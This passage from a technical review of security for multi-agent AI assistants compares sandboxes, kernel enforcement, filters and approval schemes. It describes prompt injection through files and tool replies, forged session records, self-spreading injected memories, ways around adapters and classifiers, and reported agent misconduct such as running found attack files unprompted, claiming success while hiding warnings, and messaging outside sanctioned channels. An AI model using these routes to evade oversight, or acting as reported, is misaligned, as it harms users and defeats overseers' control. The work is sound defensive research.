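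Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal host under all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI reached that host in all five runs, Gemini CLI reached it in one, and Claude Code never tried. Li and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools that each product gives the model. A safe result may therefore reflect what the model happened to do rather than a control that would have stopped it.

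The shell could write files outside the project under all three agents only in bypass mode, so this result does not show that the stricter modes fail. In bypass mode, the user gives up default protections such as Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompts.

Sub-agents got the same permissions as their parents. In all 45 runs, across three agents and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. Attenuation, as in Agent libOS, would allow a parent to pass on fewer permissions. If the travel agent worked like these products, a sub-agent it started only to compare hotels could write wherever the travel agent could.

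Other results differed between the products:

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a background task | Reported success, but the process kept running | Stopped it | No tool for stopping tasks |
| Sub-agent forges the sender of its report | Software rewrote the forged label | Forged label looked real | Software marked the label as data |
| Built-in write tool meets a newer version of the file | Refused to overwrite it | Overwrote it | Overwrote it |
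| Model reads a secret from another process on request | Printed it in 4 of 5 runs | Printed it in 5 of 5 | Masked it in all 5 |
| Resume a session with a forged record | Loaded it as the user's message | Loaded it as the user's message | Loaded it as the user's message |

The last result means that anyone who can edit a saved session can give the agent orders in the user's name. The agent itself may be able to do so, since Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their session records in bypass mode. None of the three restored the old permission mode on resuming, so the agent did not gain extra permissions from the forged message.

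Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a second model to approve actions. When Li and colleagues made this model's replies fail in five ways, both products blocked the action every time. But the approving model reads text that the agent wrote, which in Codex CLI includes the agent's own justification. The researchers did not test whether the model could be tricked into approving something harmful.

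### A wall around the whole assistant

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies personal assistants that users can extend with third-party skills. The researchers chose four products with different approaches to security and tried 16 attacks on each. The attacker either sent the assistant messages or supplied a skill. The researchers treated the model as untrusted, so they tested the software around it.

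| Assistant | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security first | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small program | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |

An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the table shows which attacks were possible, not how often they would succeed. IronClaw's score is partly due to missing features, which ruled out four attacks. Pirch and colleagues mostly used the recommended default settings. They repeated the IronClaw attacks with two other models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most still worked, though some needed different wording.

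NemoClaw runs OpenClaw almost unchanged inside a container that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. The container blocked requests to arbitrary websites and attacks on the program's code, configuration and stored credentials. But all five attacks between users or skills inside the container succeeded, including one that read another user's data. If the three agents ran together in such a container, it would protect the rest of the laptop from them, but it would not protect the calendar agent from the summariser.

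Separating agents is also difficult in practice. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

### Adapters and the calls they miss

AIOS uses adapters to bring agents from frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT under its control. Suppose a framework's agents call a function named `ask_model` to send prompts to a model provider. When the program starts, an adapter makes that name refer to an AIOS function. The travel agent's code still calls `ask_model`, but the call becomes an AIOS system call and joins the queue. AIOS and many of these frameworks are written in Python, which lets a program make this change while it is running.

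The adapter catches only calls that use the replaced name.

| What the travel agent's program does | Does AIOS receive the call? |
|---|---|
| Calls `ask_model` | Yes |
| Calls the original function, which another module saved before the replacement | No |
| Sends a prompt directly to the provider with the user's API key | No |
| Opens the calendar file with Python's own `open` function | No |
| Starts another program that does any of these things | No |

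These calls can occur without any attack. If a new version of the framework adds a second function for model calls, the adapter will miss it until someone updates the adapter.

Even a complete set of adapters would not confine a hostile agent. Zou and colleagues confirm from AIOS's source code that agents submitted to its server run in the server's process, so they can bypass AIOS's system calls.

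AgentKernel also uses adapters, one each for the model, the tools and stored data. Here they are supposed to be the only way to reach these resources, because the agent has no credentials of its own. Zou and colleagues state that their whole security argument depends on this assumption. If the agent still has an API key, direct access to the disk or another connection to a tool, some requests will avoid the check. Zou and colleagues call enforcing the assumption "a deployment responsibility", so whoever installs the system must find and close the other routes.

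That weakens the paper's claim that the design makes the boundary impossible to bypass. AgentKernel can also run as a library inside the agent's program, although the paper criticises other systems for sharing a process with the agent. In that form, its protection would depend on the agent not having credentials and on whatever the host enforces.

AgentKernel's design includes host enforcement for tools. Before a tool starts, a privileged program works out which files and network addresses that particular call may use, and installs the list in the Linux kernel. The list also applies to any process the tool starts.

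### Kernel rules with explanations

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built and measured a system that enforces agents' policies in the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel after an automatic safety check. ActPlane puts labels on processes, files and network addresses, and passes them on as data moves. The user could have a rule that no process which has read the calendar may connect to any address except the model provider's. It would work like this:

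1. The summariser runs `tidy.py`, which opens the calendar. ActPlane labels the process "calendar".
2. The script copies the appointments to a file called `notes.txt`, which gets the same label.
3. Another program reads `notes.txt` and gets the label too.
4. That program tries to connect to an unknown web server. The kernel refuses, and ActPlane tells the agent which rule applied and why.

A hook on the file-reading tool would have missed all four steps. But because of the exception for the model provider, the appointments can still leave the laptop in a prompt if the provider runs the model on its own servers. The kernel can't read that prompt because the connection is encrypted.

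An ordinary sandbox returns only an error such as "permission denied", and the agent might then look for another way to do the same thing. In tests, agents complied after 97.7 per cent of detected violations when ActPlane returned an explanation, and after 31.4 per cent when the same kernel engine returned none.

Someone has to turn instructions into rules that the kernel can apply. The kernel can't enforce "Run the tests before saving a new version" until someone specifies the test command. ActPlane lets the agent write such rules because the agent has usually read the project already. The agent can add restrictions for itself and the processes it starts, but it can't weaken any rule loaded before it began. If injected text takes over the agent, the user's earlier rules still hold, but the agent's own rules offer no protection.

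Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects to see how many a kernel could enforce. About 17 per cent concerned matters such as reasoning or style, and 38 per cent required checking a file's contents. ActPlane can enforce the remaining 45 per cent, which concern commands, file accesses, network connections or the order of events.

They then compared five systems on 190 recorded action sequences, 114 of which broke a rule. An outcome counted as correct if the agent returned to compliance after a violation or if the system let permitted work continue.

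| System | Where it checks | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as filter | Tool calls | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching | Tool calls | 45.3% |
| FIDES | Tool calls, with labels | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | Linux kernel | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | Linux kernel | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of violations, against 34 to 40 per cent for the three systems that check tool calls. Those systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but missed nearly all violations hidden in another file. Zheng and colleagues built the test around such indirect paths, so the totals don't show how often real agents use them.

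When ActPlane gave explanations, it wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, compared with one when it gave none. Most of these errors came from rules that were too broad, and agents probably obeyed a mistaken explanation more readily than a bare refusal.

ActPlane added little delay. With 32 rules loaded, a recorded agent session took 1.9 per cent longer, and compiling Linux, which starts many processes and opens many files, took 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the increase stayed below 8.4 per cent. No rule fired in these tests, so the figures exclude the time an agent needs to recover from a refusal.

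In a separate test on 361 workplace and personal tasks, agents without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of those actions. The 28 it missed included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes inside an online service, none of which its kernel hooks could detect. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it. Another model had written the rules from each task's description, which often named the dangerous action. A prompt injection, such as a hostile hotel review, would arrive after the rules were in place, so this result may not carry over to such attacks.

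Nono is an open-source sandbox that uses the host kernel's own protections, Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files and network connections, for itself and everything it starts. In their comparison of agent systems, Zou and colleagues gave Nono their top rating for sandboxing, but no credit for tracking where an agent's inputs or memories came from. They based these ratings on their reading of a rival's documentation, not on measurements. A user who wanted Nono to keep the summariser away from the calendar would have to run each agent in its own sandbox, with its own list of permitted files.

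### Accounts and permissions for agents

All these host protections would be simpler to use if the operating system could distinguish an agent from its user. Shivam (2026) reported in October, in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, that Microsoft was developing separate accounts for agents in Windows 11. An agent would start with few permissions, receive access only to what the user explicitly provides, and work in an area apart from the user's desktop. Microsoft is also developing a way to run MCP servers under such an account.

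If each of the three agents had its own account, ordinary file permissions could block the summariser from accessing the calendar file, whether it used a file tool or a script. If all three shared one account, the permissions would separate them from the user but not from each other.

According to Shivam, Apple's announcement concerns full disk access on macOS, a permission that gives an application access to nearly everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple intended it for programs such as backup software, but agents can use it too. Apple plans to require a more explicit action from the user to grant it, but has not said when or how. The change may lead fewer people to grant the permission, but it would not limit what an agent can read once the permission is granted. Whether an agent should be able to email what it finds in a file is also a separate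 question from whether it may read the file.

### A new layer or the existing one

Zou and colleagues argue that better use of the host operating system will not be enough. A hidden instruction in a tool's reply is valid data and breaks no rule about files or network connections. When one agent gives another too much authority, the host can detect only an ordinary message between processes. Zou and colleagues therefore want a new mandatory layer that identifies agents and tracks the origins of what they read and remember, with the host kernel as a backstop.

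Pirch and colleagues put more weight on established techniques. They found that many weaknesses in the four assistants were ones that operating systems addressed long ago with separate processes, narrow permissions, network filters and protected logs. They accept that some agent functions remain insecure by design, because a model can't reliably separate instructions from data.

Li and colleagues object to both approaches as they are usually carried out, because a sandbox around an agent, or a new system beneath it, leaves the agent's interior unprotected. They want the missing protections in the software that runs the model. Their strongest evidence is five problems that no operating-system defence solves as it stands:

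- the agent writes its own log
- a resumed session trusts whatever it loads
- the agent has no trusted clock
- errors arrive as text that can influence the model
- tokens are also money

The first two seem less novel than the others. If a program under a separate account wrote the log and the saved session, ordinary file permissions would keep the agent from changing them. Linux can also mark a log so that programs may add entries but not alter old ones. The host already has these protections, but the agents' developers didn't use them.

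The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since all three teams treat the model as untrusted and want the check outside it. In the running example, the choice depends on whether the host can identify what the rule is about. It can identify the calendar file and a web server, so separate accounts and network rules can protect these without a new layer. But if one memory program keeps all the agents' shared notes in a single database, the host can detect only that this program read its own file, not whether the note was about an oncology appointment or a hotel.

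The user could keep each agent's notes in a separate file under a separate account, and the host could then enforce something close to AIOS's privilege groups. But searching all the notes by meaning would still require a program that can read every file and decide which results each agent may receive. That program would again be an agent layer, and the host would have to prevent the agents from opening the files without it.

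## What a permission check cannot tell about a permitted message

Suppose the user has made the permission checks impossible to bypass. Each agent runs under its own account, a broker carries all messages, and the travel agent is allowed to ask the summariser about hotels. The user wants a room near the clinic for the night before the appointment and has authorised one payment of up to €200 through a booking site. The travel agent asks about Hotel Aurora, and the summariser replies, "Quiet and clean, five minutes on foot from the clinic. It often sells out, so guests should take the non-refundable rate at once."

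The hotel is in fact eight kilometres from the clinic. The travel agent pays €180 for a non-refundable room, and every check passes because the sender was genuine, the channel was open, and the payment was within the agent's rights and budget. A strict integrity rule would have stopped the payment because strangers' text influenced it, but it would also stop every booking based on honest reviews. If the user makes an exception for choosing hotels, the false summary gets through as well. CaMeL and FIDES can keep a review from adding a bank transfer to the plan, but a review can still determine which hotel the agent books.

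A reviewer may have planted the advice to book at once, which the summariser then repeated as its own. This would be prompt injection passing from one agent to another. The wrong distance may be an honest error, with the summariser mixing up the reviews of two hotels that share a name. Agents can also cooperate towards an end their operator did not want, even when every message between them is true and permitted.

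### Instructions that travel as status reports

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for teams of agents. In a typical team, a coordinating agent assigns work to others that read files, browse the web or run code. The researchers had the team open a web page that contained a false error report. The browsing agent passed the report on as the result of its task, and the coordinating agent then had another agent run the attacker's program. This is another case of the confused deputy, in which the attacker's request reached the coordinating agent as another agent's report on its work.

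The attack's average success rate across the models was 45 to 64 per cent, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. These averages are only approximate, because the printed figures for single models give higher averages, up to 77 per cent. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 1 per cent of trials. GPT-4o never ran such a program when the user asked for it directly, but ran one in 58 to 90 per cent of trials when the request came through the team. Training a model to refuse a harmful request therefore did not protect the team from the same request in another form.

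The models in these tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives newer figures for a harder attack, in which the agents cannot message one another. Each simulated user has a personal assistant with a private memory. The users exchange ordinary files and ask their assistants to read, write or edit them. The attacker plants text in one file. For the attack to continue, an assistant has to save the attacker's aim in its memory and write it into a later, unrelated file, and another assistant has to save it from that file into its own memory.

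The main version of the attack also gets each assistant to send its new files through the attacker's web service, which restores the planted text to its original wording. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 assistants and ran each group twice with each model. A chain of length four means the attack passed through four assistants in a row.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the aim | Runs with a chain of at least four | Estimated chance that a chain continues at each step |
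|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 0.98 |

If the planted file reaches at least one assistant with probability $S(1)$ and each further step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a chain of length $h$ is

$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}.$$

For GPT-5.6 Luna, $S(1)$ was 0.80, so the calculated share for a chain of four is $0.80 \times 0.71^3$, or about 29 per cent. The observed share was lower, partly because some simulations ended before the chain did.

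Assistants that read a file carrying the attack adopted its aim in 69 to 100 per cent of cases, but they met such files in only 18 to 55 per cent of their reads, which limited the spread. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. One file in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulation kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have picked up the attack again from the file.

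An access manager would have allowed nearly all of this, because users had asked for each read and write. The exception is the connection to the attacker's service. OpenClaw, the program that ran the assistants, lets them contact public websites by default, but a list of approved hosts would block that connection. The attack would then depend on the assistants copying the text from memory, and the text degrades at each step because they shorten and reword it.

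The attack was also expensive to develop. An AI agent searched for wording that worked against each model, and this took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, about 20 per cent of chains reached a second assistant.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) reports less alarming results from an experiment in which six agents shared a coding project and one was given a belief to spread by private message. An agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. Concern for whales spread easily. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spreading a belief was also much harder when the first agent could reach only one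 other, which then had to convert the rest.

A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and expect larger populations of agents to strain such protections more. The result probably differs from that of the file experiment because a colleague who starts preaching in the middle of a coding project is easier to notice than a line in a work document about how to handle future files, which looks like routine procedure. A warning about contagious ideas would not protect the travel agent from a false walking distance, because stating a distance is not an attempt to recruit anyone.

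### Errors that nobody planted

Suppose Hotel Aurora allows free cancellation until 7 June, and the summariser reports 17 June. The travel agent repeats the date to the calendar agent, which sets a reminder for 16 June. When the user asks whether the date is right, the travel agent checks the calendar and finds that the reminder is consistent with 17 June.

This agreement is worthless because both agents got the date from the summariser. If two agents read the hotel's terms separately and each misread them 5 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would be wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases. If one copies from the other, both are wrong in 5 per cent. Longer chains also give more opportunities for a first mistake. With an error rate of $e$ per step, the chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is

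$$1-(1-e)^n,$$

which is about 18 per cent for ten steps at 2 per cent each.

Research on such errors is less developed than research on attacks. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, wrong information from one agent can mislead a whole network and make it hard to restore. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an error in another organisation's agent can enter a company's network by a path the company can't observe or control. These accounts explain how the failure can happen but don't show how often it does.

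Some of the attack experiments show failures in which every agent was honest. In several of the Crew AI trials by Triedman and colleagues, the coding agent recognised a program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but then reported success without mentioning the danger. The coordinating agent, which decided what to do next, never received the warning and had the coding agent run the program. In an AutoGen trial, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. After finishing, the agents explored the folder on their own initiative, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

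The results in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also suggest that assistants are more likely to pass on a claim than an instruction. Assistants that had adopted the planted aim repeated it in 69 per cent of the files they wrote, and repeated the instruction word for word in 55 per cent, with much lower rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. The comparison is imperfect because paraphrases counted for the claim but not for the instruction. The claims also came with an order to remember them, so an ordinary mistake might disappear sooner.

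Labels that name every contributor to a text could help a program detect false agreement. They would not show that the date was wrong, but they could show that the travel agent's date and the calendar's date both came from the summariser. The program could then fetch the hotel's own terms instead of counting two confirmations.

### Filters that judge meaning

Permission checks don't examine what a message means, so some designers add a model to judge its meaning. AgentKernel, designed by Zou and colleagues, passes incoming text through four layers. The first records where the text came from, and the second looks for known attack patterns. The third, a "semantic firewall", uses a small language model to check whether the text is meant to manipulate the agent. The fourth looks for manipulation spread over several turns of a conversation.

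A filter of this kind can be tuned to miss fewer attacks only at the price of more false alarms, and attacks are rare, which makes the false alarms dominate. Suppose the agents exchange 10,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that detects 95 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones raises about 9.5 true alarms on average. It also raises $0.02 \times 9{,}990$, or about 200, false ones. The chance that a flagged message is harmful is

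$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 199.8} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless message in a thousand for even half of its alarms to be genuine. These rates are illustrative and do not come from tests of AgentKernel.

A second filter moves the problem around. The following figures assume that both filters have the same rates and make their mistakes independently.

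| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9.5 | 200 |
| Two filters, either may block | 9.98 | 396 |
| Two filters, both must agree | 9.03 | 4 |

The attractive result in the last row depends heavily on the errors being independent. A customer's instruction to a hotel, such as "always confirm by phone", resembles an injected command, and two language models may well make the same mistake about it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a ready-made classifier caught every memory the main attack planted, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that were worded like instructions. Agents often send one another instructions, so a filter between them would encounter many such cases.

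An attacker who can retry is also more likely to get past the filter. If each new wording has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Ji and colleagues prefer fixed rules partly because of studies in which attackers optimised text against a detector until it passed, and others in which the injected text took over the model meant to catch it. The perfect detection in the file experiment was against an attack that its developers had tuned against assistants with no such filter, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who expects one.

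Zou and colleagues accept that an attacker who understands their classifier can write text that it misses. They expect the other layers to make this harder because each examines different features. However, the design gives text from agents with a verified identity more initial trust and applies stricter thresholds to less trusted sources, which is a weakness when agents pass text to each other. The summariser's identity is genuine, so a planted instruction may face a more lenient filter in the summary than in the original review. Keeping the review's label on the summary would avoid this if the filter used the lower of the two trust levels.

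No filter setting would catch an error in the walking distance, because "five minutes on foot from the clinic" has the same form whether it is true or false. A model could judge whether it is true only by consulting a map.

### What a person needs in order to decide

The other common addition is to ask the user, as AIOS does with `ask_permission`. A dialog that reads "Pay €180 to Hotel Aurora?" gives the user no reason to refuse. To catch the mistake, the user must know that the rate is non-refundable, that the hotel's distance from the clinic comes from a single guest review, and that nobody has checked that distance against the address. The first fact is in the booking request, the second is in the record of sources, and the third requires a separate check.

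Software outside the agent has to assemble such a dialog. If the travel agent wrote it, the agent would probably explain that the hotel is five minutes from the clinic, because that is what its context contains. The dialog also has to appear before the payment and describe exactly what will happen if the user agrees.

Users are unlikely to decide carefully when they are asked for approval often. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) counted the requests that different rules would have produced in 52 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 28,087 tool calls. A rule requiring approval before every change would have interrupted the user 14,974 times, or about 288 times per session. Letting approved commands run without asking only partly solved the problem, because 39 per cent of the agents' shell commands combined several operations or contained small programs, and a list of approved commands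 can't safely cover those.

Zhao relies on a 2012 study of Android permission dialogs and a 2013 study of browser warnings for evidence of how people respond to prompts. Users in such studies often ignored, misunderstood or clicked through the prompts, and the design and frequency of the prompts strongly affected whether people paid attention. It is reasonable to expect the same of people who supervise agents, but neither study tested them, and Zhao did not test users either.

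Filters and approvals also weaken each other when a system sends every alarm to the user. With the filter above, the user would get about 209 alarms for every 10 harmful messages. If the user examined one alarm in five and approved the rest, the filter and the user together would stop about 1.9 of the 10 harmful messages, although the filter detected 9.5.

### Asking once at the end

Zhao's proposal, published in October 2026, is to ask less often by making most actions reversible. Aegis OS manages coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. Instead of changing the user's project directly, an agent works as follows:

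1. Aegis OS makes a private copy of the project. The copy shares disk space with the original until the agent changes a file, so copying 1,000 files takes about 6 milliseconds on a Mac.
2. The agent edits, compiles and tests inside the copy without asking. The host kernel keeps it from writing elsewhere, and a proxy limits its network connections. The agent holds placeholders for passwords and keys, which the proxy replaces with the real ones only for permitted operations at permitted addresses.
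3. When the agent finishes, it asks to commit its changes to the real project. The user can approve a single commit or grant a lease, which covers further commits for a limited time.
4. Aegis OS compares the agent's copy with the project as it was at the start and as it is now. It combines edits to different lines. If two agents changed the same line differently, it rejects the whole commit and leaves the project as it was.

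Together these steps form a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. An agent that breaks the code in its copy can return to an earlier snapshot. Restoring 200 damaged files took about 9 milliseconds.

| Rule for asking, applied to the 52 real sessions | Requests | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Before every change | 14,974 | 288 |
| Before changes outside a list of approved commands | 8,016 | 154 |
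| Once per commit, from a private copy | 1,397 | 27 |
| Aegis OS with leases | 315 | 6 |

All the sessions came from one organisation. In a separate scripted test of 50 tasks, one approval per task cut requests from 860 to 50, and a one-hour lease cut them to one.

Zhao also estimates the time this saves, assuming that each request takes a person five seconds. That assumption favours Aegis OS, because a request to commit covers everything the agent did during the task, and reading the changes from a 30-step task takes much longer than approving one edit. The lease saves that time because nobody reads the changes, except those to certain sensitive files. The fall from 50 requests to one therefore shows that people make fewer decisions, but not whether those decisions are better.

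None of the 80 attacks succeeded against Aegis OS on macOS or Linux. A simpler sandbox, which Zhao modelled on those in current coding agents, let 68 through when it had network access. Zhao wrote ten attacks for each of eight categories, and most categories target a particular component, so the result shows that the components work as intended. Twenty of the 80 were conflicting edits by two agents, which can happen without an attacker. No category covers a harmful change to ordinary source code.

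That gap matters because Aegis OS always requires approval for changes to files that run automatically, such as build scripts, but a lease allows changes to ordinary code without it. If instructions on a hostile web page lead an agent to add a flaw to the login code, the flaw can enter the project without review and cause harm when the user runs the program outside the sandbox. Zhao calls this an open problem and recommends reviewing the changes or running the program inside the sandbox too.

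A rollback also restores only files. If the agent has permission to post reports on a project's public page, injected text could make it include private source code in one. The proxy searches outgoing text for passwords and keys, but it has no pattern for a company's own code, and people who had read the report would still know what it contained after it was deleted. A rollback cannot undo a payment, an email or an answer to another agent outside the sandbox either, so Aegis OS has to ask for approval before such acts or limit them in advance.

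### When the harmful act is part of the job

The designers of these systems have a good reply to the weakness of filters and approvals. The layer does not have to recognise a bad message if it limits what the recipient can do after believing it. AgentKernel makes its decisions mainly with fixed rules and uses models only as an addition. An agent's effective rights are those that its developer, its operator and the current context all allow:

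$$S_{\text{effective}} = S_{\text{developer}} \cap S_{\text{operator}} \cap S_{\text{context}}$$

The host kernel then enforces those limits on each tool. A message that gets past all four filtering layers still can't make the travel agent use a right it doesn't have.

This puts a ceiling on the damage. If $h(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ would do and $A$ is the set of permitted actions, a deceived agent that takes one action can do at most

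$$\max_{a \in A} h(a).$$

How useful that ceiling is depends on whether the designer can remove the worst actions from $A$ and keep the ones the task needs.

| What a false message leads the travel agent to do | A limit that would stop it | Can the agent still book a suitable hotel? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer €180 to a stranger | Pay only through the booking site | Yes |
| Book a suite for €2,000 | Spend no more than €200 | Yes |
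| Send the hotel the medical appointment | Share only the dates of the stay | Yes |
| Book the wrong hotel for €180 | Make no bookings | No |

The reply works well for the first three rows, and task ceilings are a practical way to set such limits. In the last row, the harmful and useful acts are both €180 payments to a hotel through the booking site, and they differ only in where the hotel is. The user could restrict bookings to hotels within a kilometre of the clinic, and software could check each address against a map, but only if someone had thought of distance beforehand. Other problems, such as a building site next door or a broken lift, would need their own rules.

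A coding agent is permitted to run programs, so a malicious message can lead to much more harm. An isolated container protects the rest of the computer, but not the data that the agent needs inside the container to do its work. Triedman and colleagues tested this with Crew AI, using a malicious web page or local file that told the team of agents to collect personal details and send them to the attacker. Depending on the models, the attack succeeded in 3 to 27 per cent of trials with a web page and in 23 to 65 per cent with a local file. A list of approved hosts would probably have stopped the agents from sending the details to the attacker, but it would not stop an agent from sending them to a host that its task requires.

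The designers also disagree about whether a harmful act within an agent's rights is a security failure. Zou and colleagues treat a poor decision that complies with the policy as a reliability problem, outside the threats they defend against. Ji and colleagues would count paying the wrong hotel as privilege escalation, because their definition covers an action's details as well as the action itself. But SEAgent's rules can't detect this error, because they work with labels, and the right and wrong hotels have the same one.

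The first position allows proofs, because a system can check compliance with a policy. But it leaves out attacks that work entirely through poor decisions. For example, an attack in which a competitor plants a false review and a fault in which a summariser mixes up two hotels can lead to the same booking, because the travel agent receives the same sentence in both cases.

In such cases, the remaining protections are to check the facts and to limit the harm from a wrong decision. The travel agent can look up the hotel's address before it pays, using a source that the reviews can't influence. The user can also pay to keep the booking reversible, much as Aegis OS keeps changes to files reversible. If the room costs €180, or €195 with a refund option, the extra €15 is worth paying once the chance of having to cancel exceeds about 8 per cent (15/180). This works only when the other party allows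 the decision to be reversed, and a hotel that expected complaints might sell only non-refundable rooms.
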